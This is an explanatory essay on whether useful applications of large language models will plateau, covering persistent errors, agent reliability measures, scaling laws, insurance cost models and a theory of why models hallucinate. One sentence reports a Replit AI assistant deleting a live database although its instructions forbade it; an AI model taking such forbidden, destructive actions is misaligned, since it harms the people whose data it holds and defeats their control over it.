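# Whether useful applications of large language models will plateau: persistent errors and the case for new paradigms

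## The argument for a plateau, step by step

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, as do many programs that write software or answer customers' questions. These systems have improved quickly but unevenly since 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from a basic mistake in a long job.

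Some researchers believe that such errors result from how developers build and train LLMs. If so, newer models may keep scoring higher on tests, but the range of work they are worth using for may stop growing until someone invents a different kind of system.

### How an LLM works

An LLM is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold whatever the network has learned. A program sets them during training by showing the network examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights to make the next attempt slightly better.

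Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on the others, so that a pronoun can pick up information from a name several sentences back. The final layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

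Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers show the base model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences. For mathematics and code, they can come from a program that checks the result, for example by running the code against tests.

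Since 2024 much of the progress has come from reasoning models. Developers train these to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that responded at once answered "sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model worked through the clues, tried a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, and answered "coffee bean".

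An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes an action, receives the result as text and chooses the next action. Agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a mistake can do damage before anyone sees it.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It can draw on whatever is in its current input, including the conversation so far, but doing a job does not change the network. Developers release updated versions from time to time. The "current paradigm" is the combination of transformers, pretraining on text, post-training with rewards, and fixed weights in use.

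### The premises

Defenders of the plateau view usually argue for one or two parts of it and take the rest for granted. In full, it runs like this:

1. Some kinds of error persist as LLMs improve.
2. Those errors come from the design, so more of the same data, computing power and training will not remove them.
3. Many valuable applications need fewer errors than the design allows.
4. Patches, such as human reviewers or extra checking software, cost too much to close the gap in most of those applications.
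5. So the range of useful applications will level off until a new paradigm arrives.

"Persist" in the first premise can mean two things. It may mean only that the error rate never reaches zero. That is easy to believe, but it does not imply a plateau, because an error rate that keeps falling will keep making new uses possible. Or it may mean that the error rate has a floor above zero. The conclusion follows only if such a floor exists and is higher than the error rate that employers and customers will tolerate.

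*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents the boldest version of the first two premises. It lists five failures that persist despite scaling (making models larger and training them on more data), including degraded reasoning and hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible false statement as fact. The paper traces all five to mathematical limits on what programs can compute, how much information a finite system can hold, and how much anyone can learn from a finite sample.

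*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) makes a less formal case for the second premise by collecting simple tasks that the models of early 2025 failed. For instance, when asked for the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle, several models moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, although an online solver had found a solution in 15. The essay grants that training on any one of these tasks would fix that failure, but it argues that the failures are evidence because all the training the models had already received did not carry over to such easy tasks.

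That reasoning means a laboratory cannot refute the claim just by training its next model on the published examples. It also makes the claim hard to test, since the essay states in advance that success on every listed task would change nothing. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) responds to this problem by asking sceptics to name beforehand the specific line that LLMs will not cross. Carlini, a security researcher who once expected LLMs to remain toys, was confident around 2021 that training on next-token prediction could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, and he turned out to be wrong. He writes that taller towers and hot-air balloons can get us closer to the moon, but physics explains why neither will reach it. Nobody has a comparable law for LLMs. Carlini still suspects that some obstacle exists, but admits he has no idea what it is.

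The third premise has better direct support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques can lower failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes settings. This doesn't show that failure rates will stay too high for most useful work, however. Carlini points out that people already cope with unreliable answers on the internet, and that programmers can often run code to find out whether it works. If a model calls a function that does not exist, the program fails, and the model can read the error message and try again.

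Checking of this kind works around a model's errors without removing them, which is why the argument needs its fourth premise. Almost any error rate is tolerable if a competent person reviews every output, but the review may take as long as doing the work. An automatic test, however, can cost almost nothing. The same model with the same flaws may therefore be worth a lot in one trade and very little in another. The fourth premise is a claim about costs, and studying neural networks alone cannot settle it.

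### Steven Byrnes and other holders of the view

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, gave the position an early name in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects LLMs to level off before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world, and he counted himself as one. He wrote that some people believe this because they have a theory of what transformative AI requires and think that LLMs are not built to do it. Others are unimpressed by current models and expect data or computing power to run out before the models get far enough.

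Byrnes chose not to argue for the belief, partly because he did not want to help anyone build a more powerful system. He has since explained part of his reasoning in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He holds that an LLM's real understanding has to be in its weights, so a model given material on an unfamiliar field in its input cannot come to understand that field the way a student does over several months. Another participant replied that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them later.

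Byrnes argued in 2023 that a plateau in LLMs would be poor grounds for comfort. The field had changed beyond recognition in the previous 10 or 20 years, and he thought another 10 or 20 would be more than enough for researchers to invent a new technique and scale it up. Someone who is sure that LLMs will plateau can be fairly sure that transformative AI won't arrive next year, but can't be sure of much beyond that.

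Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) puts rough numbers on the same point using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The usual formula is that if *a* years have passed since the last comparable breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the median wait for an invention of the same size is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. The formula uses no information about AI except a date, and the answer depends on which past inventions count. Still, the estimates show that "LLMs are not enough" is weak support for "powerful AI is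 decades away".

Others who hold this view disagree about what is missing. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), expects LLMs to remain useful tools. Taylor Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, expects a plateau because LLMs manage only the shallower of two kinds of thinking. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants networks that predict abstract summaries of data instead of individual words, according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the inability to learn on the job a major bottleneck. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agrees with Patel, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem is easier than it looks.

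### Capability and usefulness can come apart

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the 2023 essay, standing by its substance but regretting the word "plateau". He thinks LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at certain others that are very important. Chess engines show a similar pattern. Stockfish 18 crushes Stockfish 17, which crushes Stockfish 16, with no levelling off, but no version will ever do anything except play chess. On an exam that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, the engines would never rise above 50%.

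In this case, applications plateau while capability keeps improving. Benchmarks can hide this plateau because most of their tasks are short and well defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do well in tests and worse in ordinary use.

Applications can also multiply while capability stays flat. In one of the two futures that Carlini sketches, models reach their maximum ability after a year or two and then only become cheaper and faster. Companies would still spend years building them into products, much as most uses of engines and databases came long after their invention.

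Slow adoption could therefore mean either that the models are not good enough or that firms take time to reorganise around a new tool. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses the second explanation as "cope", an excuse for the models' missing capabilities. Borrowing an argument from Byrnes, he notes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away. The comparison is a good argument against anyone who claims that today's models are already like skilled workers. It is weaker as a general rule, because a tool with odd gaps in its abilities may be very valuable once a firm has learned where the gaps are, and learning that takes time.

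A real halt in capability gains would not prove the argument right by itself either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as plausible because of bottlenecks in data or energy. Carlini adds money as a possible bottleneck and draws a comparison with the American space programme. Its budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, but then its share of government spending fell by half, even though rockets had not reached a design limit. A shortage of chips or patient investors could also stop LLMs from improving, and a new architecture might need just as many of both.

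### Four levels at which an error can arise

The second premise, that errors come "from the design", runs together several different sources. It helps to separate four.

The deepest limit applies to any possible system. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. An LLM that faces such questions must sometimes answer wrongly or fail to answer, and so must whatever replaces it.

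The next step in the argument concerns the training objective and the data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that it has not seen often enough. But pretraining still pushes the model towards text that resembles its training data, in which people's birthdays come with dates. The analysis does not rely on any property of transformers, so another architecture trained on the same text with the same objective would be open to the same kind of error.

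Errors at the third level come from the transformer itself. In transformers that generate text, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, a restriction called causal masking. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), cites research finding that this restriction makes models sensitive to the order of information, whatever the training data contain. Two prompts that present the same facts in a different order can therefore get different answers.

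The fourth level is current practice, which covers choices developers could change now without changing the network or the main training method. One such choice is how to score benchmarks. Most award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses will then outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, which gives developers a reason to prefer the guesser.

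Only limits specific to the transformer directly support a call for a new architecture. Limits on any possible system would also apply to the transformer's successor. This is a problem for *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, because the more firmly a failure follows from computability, the less replacing the transformer would help. Faults in current practice are reasons to improve that practice. Errors from the training objective and data are debatable, because they may justify a new way of training, which some people would call a new paradigm, but the network could still be a transformer.

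A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay similarly distinguished three claims that people often conflate. The first is that the present setup will never reach general intelligence through scale alone. The second is that a transformer will not reach it by modelling language, though it might with another objective or other kinds of data. The third is that a language model will not reach it with the transformer architecture, though it might with another. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to find than evidence for the third.

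Many errors have sources at more than one level, and labels in the literature can obscure this. Song and colleagues use "fundamental" only for failures that are usually intrinsic to LLM architectures, and they include human-like cognitive biases among these. But they trace those biases to human writing in the pretraining data, features of the transformer such as causal masking, and post-training on the judgements of biased raters. A new architecture would remove only the second of these causes.

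## How low an error rate an application needs, and what each reduction costs

Errors hold back an application only if they cost more than the automation saves, whatever level they come from. We can use simple arithmetic to work out how accurate a model has to be and how far checking can make up for its mistakes.

### A cost model

Suppose an insurer uses an LLM to process claims. Let *s* be the amount the insurer saves per claim compared with paying a person, *e* the share of claims the model gets wrong, and *L* the average loss from an uncaught error. If nobody checks the model's work, the insurer gains an average of *s* − *eL* per claim, so the LLM is worth using if *e* is below *s*/*L*.

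The insurer could also pay someone to check every claim. If a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors, the gain is *s* − *c* − *e*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is better than not checking when the loss it prevents, *edL*, is greater than *c*.

Suppose an insurer saves $20 on each claim a model handles, loses $2,000 on each undetected error, and can check each claim for $8, which catches 90% of errors. If the model gets 3% of claims wrong, unchecked errors cost an average of $60 per claim, for a net loss of $40. With checking, the insurer gains an average of $6 per claim.

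| Share of claims wrong | Gain per claim, unchecked | Gain per claim, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$180 | −$8 |
| 6% | −$100 | $0 |
| 3% | −$40 | $6 |
| 1% | $0 | $10 |
| 0.44% | $11 | $11 |
| 0.1% | $18 | $12 |

The insurer breaks even at an error rate of 1% without checks and 6% with them. Below about 0.44%, it should stop checking, because the checks cost more than the errors they would catch.

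When results are cheaper to check, a model can make more errors and still be useful. If a program could test each result for 10 cents and catch 99% of errors, and a person then handled every claim that failed the test, a model that was wrong almost half the time would still be worth using. But if checking a claim takes as long as processing it, using the model and checking its results can never save money, so the model's error rate must be below 1% without checks.

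The quality of the check matters as much as its price. At an error rate of 3%, the $8 reviewer has to catch at least 80% of the errors for the insurer to break even. That may be hard for a reviewer who starts to skim because 97 of every 100 claims are correct. If the reviewer catches only 60%, the insurer loses $12 per claim.

So far the model assumes that the person the LLM replaces never makes a mistake. If people get a share *h* of claims wrong, with the same consequences, unchecked use pays whenever *e* is below *h* + *s*/*L*. For example, if human claims handlers get 2% wrong, the break-even point for the LLM rises from 1% to 3%. An LLM needs to be nearly perfect only where people are too, or where its mistakes do more damage than theirs. That could happen if one model misreads a clause the same way on every claim, since ten handlers would probably not all make the same mistake.

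The average loss can also mislead. An *L* of about $2,000 could mean that most errors cost $10 and one in a thousand costs $2 million. A trial on 300 claims would then probably find nine $10 errors and look like a success. Rare, expensive failures do happen. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

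A firm that knows a model's average error rate still needs to know whether the errors occur at random and whether it can tell which results to doubt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They defined twelve measures in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

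An agent is consistent if it gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all of them or fails in all of them, because the result is predictable either way. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

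Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes, or the user phrases the same request differently.

Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results, in terms of calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds about as often as its confidence implies, for example on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

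The fourth group, safety, covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm results. The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, which averages the other three groups, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months. An updated conference version from later that year covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team ran them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a simulated airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail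 with a probability of 20%.

In both versions, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but almost not at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

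Other measures did improve. Recent models recover well from crashed tools, break fewer rules and state confidence closer to their real success rates. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) similarly finds that larger models tend to be better calibrated. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks they will fail, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

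GPT-5.5's results are uneven. On GAIA it completes 62.8% of the tasks, with a consistency of 0.61 out of 1 and an overall reliability of 0.79, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. It does better on the airline tasks, where Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and a reliability of 0.89. Rewording the instructions had no measurable effect on it there. Its discrimination score was 0.72, which means that its confidence was higher on a task it got right than on one it got wrong about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

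Better discrimination between correct and incorrect outputs can make an application more profitable. Suppose the insurer's model is still wrong on 3% of claims but marks a tenth of all claims as doubtful, including every claim it gets wrong. Checking only the doubtful claims would cost an average of 80 cents per claim, and the insurer's gain per claim would rise from $6 to $13.20. If the marks were unrelated to the errors, the same number of checks would catch only 9% of the errors, and the insurer would lose $35.40 per claim.

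The study has some weaknesses as evidence for a plateau. It uses only two benchmarks, and its τ-bench results cover 26 tasks, so one task can move a model's accuracy by almost four percentage points. It used one agent program on each benchmark and has not yet covered widely used ones such as Claude Code. Most models already score close to the maximum for coping with failed tools and changed formats, so those parts of the average have little room to rise. The consistency scores are stronger evidence, because they started low, with room to rise, and have stayed low.

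Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the first version, argue that high-stakes work without human review needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that LLM agents are on course to reach it. In the cost model, those figures fit tasks where an error costs 1,000 to 100,000 times what automation saves, or $20,000 to $2 million if automation saves $20. Plenty of work has much lower stakes, especially if a person reviews the output anyway. The study notes that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability.

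The post also concedes that a straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. It argues against that extrapolation on the grounds that going from 99% to 99.9% will probably be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Equal difficulty at each step can still allow steady progress. If every tenfold cut in errors took two years, an agent could go from 90% to 99.9% in four years. The forecast therefore depends on what each step requires.

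### The price of a tenfold cut

Suppose the error rate *e* is proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the computing power (compute) used in training and *a* is a fixed exponent. Cutting errors tenfold then takes 10^(1/*a*) times as much compute, which is 100 times as much if *a* is 0.5 and ten billion times as much if *a* is 0.1. Reducing the insurer's model's error rate from 3% to 1%, where it could work unchecked, would take 9 times the compute if *a* is 0.5 and about 59,000 times if *a* is 0.1. The $8 reviewer, by contrast, cuts undetected errors tenfold immediately.

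*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that the real exponent is at the bad end of this range. It starts from scaling laws, published by OpenAI in 2020, that describe how a model's loss falls as its training run gets bigger. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. The exponents were 0.095 for the amount of data, 0.075 for the number of weights and 0.05 for compute.

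Coveney and Succi treat the loss as an error and round the exponent up to 0.1, which they call generous. They compare it with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random samples. Monte Carlo has an exponent of 0.5, and scientists already consider it slow. With an exponent of 0.05, cutting the error tenfold takes 10²⁰ times as much compute. They accept that bigger models have kept improving. The "wall" in their title refers to their conclusion that LLMs would need an impractical amount of compute to reach the accuracy that science requires.

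They also propose a cause. To learn anything complicated, a network has to turn simple, bell-shaped inputs into outputs with a much less regular distribution. Such distributions often have "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and they take far more data to estimate accurately. Large datasets also contain more coincidental patterns that a network can mistake for real ones. This explanation may be right, but the paper presents it only as plausible and does not derive the measured exponents from it.

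### Irreducible error

The 2020 formula assumes that the loss would fall to zero with unlimited resources. It can't, because text is not fully predictable. After "For lunch I had", many words are reasonable, and even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over them. Later work by DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, therefore added a constant:

Loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

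*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the irreducible loss. *A*, *B* and the exponents α and β come from fitting the curve to training runs. With *E* included as a floor, the part of the loss above it falls much faster, with exponents of about a third.

Coveney and Succi's critics made this point, and Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) replied in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They call the floor a "pedestal" and show that even a small one soon makes up most of the remaining loss. If the floor is 1% of the starting loss and the exponent is a third, this happens once *N* passes about a million. The total loss then falls slowly again, with an effective exponent in the old range of 0.05 to 0.1 or lower. They conclude that scaling is just as unsustainable as before.

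The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on counting the floor as a fault in the model, and no system given only the same text could get below that floor. If the floor is 0.2, the part above it is 0.008 and the exponent is a third, a thousandfold increase in *N* cuts the upper part to 0.0008. The total falls only about 3%, from 0.208 to 0.2008, even though the part that can improve has fallen by 90%.

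Even with the better exponents, scaling takes a lot of compute. A re-estimate of the Chinchilla law gives exponents of 0.348 for weights and 0.366 for data. Weights and data have to grow together, and training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so the exponent for compute is about 0.18. The table compares the compute needed under each assumption.

| Exponent for compute | To halve the error | To cut it to a third | To cut it to a tenth |
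|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (OpenAI's 2020 figure, total loss) | 1 million times | 3.5 billion times | 10²⁰ times |
| 0.1 (Coveney and Succi's rounded figure) | 1,024 times | 59,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.18 (Chinchilla form, loss above the floor) | 49 times | 470 times | 400,000 times |
| 0.5 (Monte Carlo simulation) | 4 times | 9 times | 100 times |

A rich company could conceivably manage a factor of 49 but not 400,000, at least with the same methods. Coveney and Succi are therefore right that pretraining alone has steeply diminishing returns, though their figure for a tenfold cut is far too high if the floor is irreducible.

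A new architecture might improve the exponents if they come from the transformer, but Succi and colleagues favour a theory in which they come from the data. This theory puts the exponent at about 4/*d*, where *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. They estimate *d* at around 100 for LLMs, which gives an exponent of 0.04. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with distance and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding passage gets longer. On either theory, a new kind of network trained to predict the same text could face similar returns.

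Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns the idea of a floor into a limit on reliability for each task. It starts from the information in the prompt. Suppose there are eight equally likely correct outputs before anyone reads the prompt, and the prompt narrows them to two. Picking one of eight takes three bits of information and the prompt supplies two, so the "reliability ceiling" is two-thirds. In general the ceiling is

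*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the desired output *Y*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt *X* removes. The proof uses a standard result, the data processing inequality, which states that processing a message cannot add information about its source. However large the model, it cannot recover what the user left out.

Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context can remove and a part that is subjective. For example, a model asked to book "the Friday flight" when there are two could look up the customer's preferences, or ask. But two readers may want different things from a poem, and no document would settle the difference. Neither part applies to formal proofs and fully specified programs, so their ceiling is 100%.

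This limit applies to any system, including people who see only the same prompt. It assumes one target output and measures how well the model can match it. That makes sense for a refund, but less for a short story, where many different versions might satisfy a reader. For code, the paper allows for this by counting all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. Treating equally acceptable stories as equivalent would remove much of the shortfall in writing.

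The paper also derives a scaling law in which the scarcer of data and model size limits performance. Adding weights without enough data, or data without enough weights, produces a plateau above the irreducible floor. The derivation assumes that patterns in language follow power laws and that networks learn them much as a simpler, well-understood statistical method would. Majumdar's conclusion that scaling will level off without changes to the architecture therefore holds only if those assumptions are correct and either data or model size runs short.

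Mistakes in a benchmark can also limit how low measured error rates can go. An earlier audit of τ-bench found mistakes, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 because even a perfect agent would have lost points on the faulty ones. Accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set. When scores stop rising on a faulty benchmark, the plateau may be due more to the benchmark's mistakes than to the models' limits.

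### Prediction loss and task errors

These scaling laws all describe how well a model predicts text, but the insurer cares about wrong claims, and the two can change by very different amounts. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and a model always picks the one it considers likelier. If training raises the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 60%, the loss on that question falls by less than half, from 0.92 to 0.51, but the model's answer changes from wrong to right. Raising the probability from 60% to 99% cuts the loss to 0.01 but doesn't change the answer.

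Measured accuracy does not follow a smooth power law either. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six multiple-choice tasks by difficulty. As models grew, accuracy on the hard questions first fell and then rose, while accuracy on the easy questions rose, dipped and then improved steadily. These opposing trends can cancel out, so average accuracy may stay flat for a while and then jump.

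Coveney and Succi acknowledge much of this in their paper. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric", note that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often has no consequences, and say that performance sometimes improves as the loss rises. They think this gap between loss and performance would disappear if LLMs had to do quantitative science, but they do not test this. In Fortune (2025), Gary Marcus recalled arguing in 2022 that the measures that improved with scale were not the ones that mattered. Changes in the loss therefore don't reliably show whether a model will make fewer mistakes at work.

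Developers can also reduce errors in ways that the pretraining exponents leave out, such as using a more efficient training method. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute to reach the same loss and the exponent is 0.1, spending the old budget on it lowers the loss by only 21%. The exponent doesn't change, so each further reduction still requires the same proportional increase in compute.

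Post-training is more promising because it can reward correct results directly instead of likely text. Coveney and Succi's own example suggests this. They contrast reasoning models such as o3 with GPT-4.5, which they describe as relying on sheer size and which cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 wrote better and expressed more empathy, but brought no substantial gains in mathematics or science. Returns to post-training may diminish too, but we can't infer how fast from the exponents for predicting text.

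A firm can also use more compute each time it runs the model. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time and each try is independent. If an automatic test reliably recognises a correct result, the firm can keep trying until one passes. Each extra try cuts the failure rate by a factor of five, which is far better than any power law in the table, and the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 99.97%. Without such a test, the firm can't tell which result is correct, and if five customers make the same request, the chance that they all get the right answer is only 33%.

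Low consistency is a serious defect in an agent that works unchecked, but it matters much less when a program can test the agent's work, because the agent can try again after a failure. Retrying does not help with a task that the agent gets wrong every time. Coveney and Succi themselves suggest using LLMs to propose ideas and other components to evaluate them. They cite AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM writes variants of a program and an automatic procedure selects the best.

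## Why language models state false things as fact

An automatic test can catch a program that crashes, but a false statement often looks just like a true one. In November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers, with no reply of "I don't know". ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

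The example comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact, and that benchmarks then give developers a reason to keep it guessing. Other researchers make the stronger claim that no LLM can stop hallucinating entirely.

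### Producing valid text and recognising it

Plausible texts, which exclude gibberish, fall into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors, each of which contains at least one falsehood. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training data are generously assumed to contain no errors. The generative error rate, err, is the probability that a text produced by the base model belongs to *E*.

Kalai and colleagues relate this rate to a task they call "Is It Valid", in which a program has to label texts as valid or erroneous. Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid. The other half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. If err_iiv is the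 share of texts that the model labels wrongly, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. The model gives some texts a probability above 1/|*E*|, and δ is the difference between those texts' share of the model's output and their share of real text.

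The factor of two comes from how the test weights its texts. If the model labels an erroneous text as valid, that text makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Now suppose the model gives too little probability to valid texts that make up 30% of real text, and so labels them as errors. These texts make up 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its output must also be texts below the threshold. Valid texts can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output, so the rest of that 30% must be errors.

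For a single birthday that the training data never mention, the bound is almost exact. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. The only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

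### Why pretraining makes δ small

The bound needs δ because some programs never make an error. A program that always outputs "I don't know" states nothing false, and neither does one that repeats random documents from an error-free training set. Both have a large δ, the first because its only output is a sentence that makes up very little of real text, and the second because it never produces valid text that is missing from its training set.

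Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of real text but only 60% of the model's output. Raising the model's probabilities for all those texts by the same factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. Training makes this kind of adjustment, so it should leave little room for more. δ is the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, which is zero at a minimum.

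A bad model can also have a small δ. For example, a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero. In practice, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

This kind of calibration measures how closely a model's output matches its training text. It differs from the calibration of an agent's stated confidence. A model has to give up this match with its training text to stop hallucinating, but it can keep its stated confidence calibrated by abstaining when that confidence is low.

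These errors therefore come from the training objective and the data, whatever the architecture. The proof does not depend on next-token prediction, so it would apply equally to a system that learned to match the same text by writing whole paragraphs at once. Kalai and colleagues also note that people, too, produce language one word at a time.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, but they have no pattern from which to work out a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare this to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could do well however many photographs it was trained on.

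"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many factual errors to expect using a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a biologist catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of new statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model will state a date in these cases as often as its training text does, and will be right about one time in 365. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

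Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the singleton rate, sr. The model's errors need not involve the singletons, since it could memorise a birthday it saw once. The singleton rate only indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data.

In full, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with *N* allows for chance, and it is large unless there are a great many examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate for birthdays is about 18% for 100 million examples but under 8% for one million. The bound cannot be much higher than this theorem makes it, because a calibrated model can come close to the singleton rate by memorising every fact it sees and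 guessing evenly among the possible answers for the rest.

The result fits the familiar observation that models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, since both appear many times in the training data. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But the theorem assumes that facts are random and unrelated. Many real facts can be partly guessed from other facts, so a model can do better on those. For example, a person's native language can often be guessed from their country of birth.

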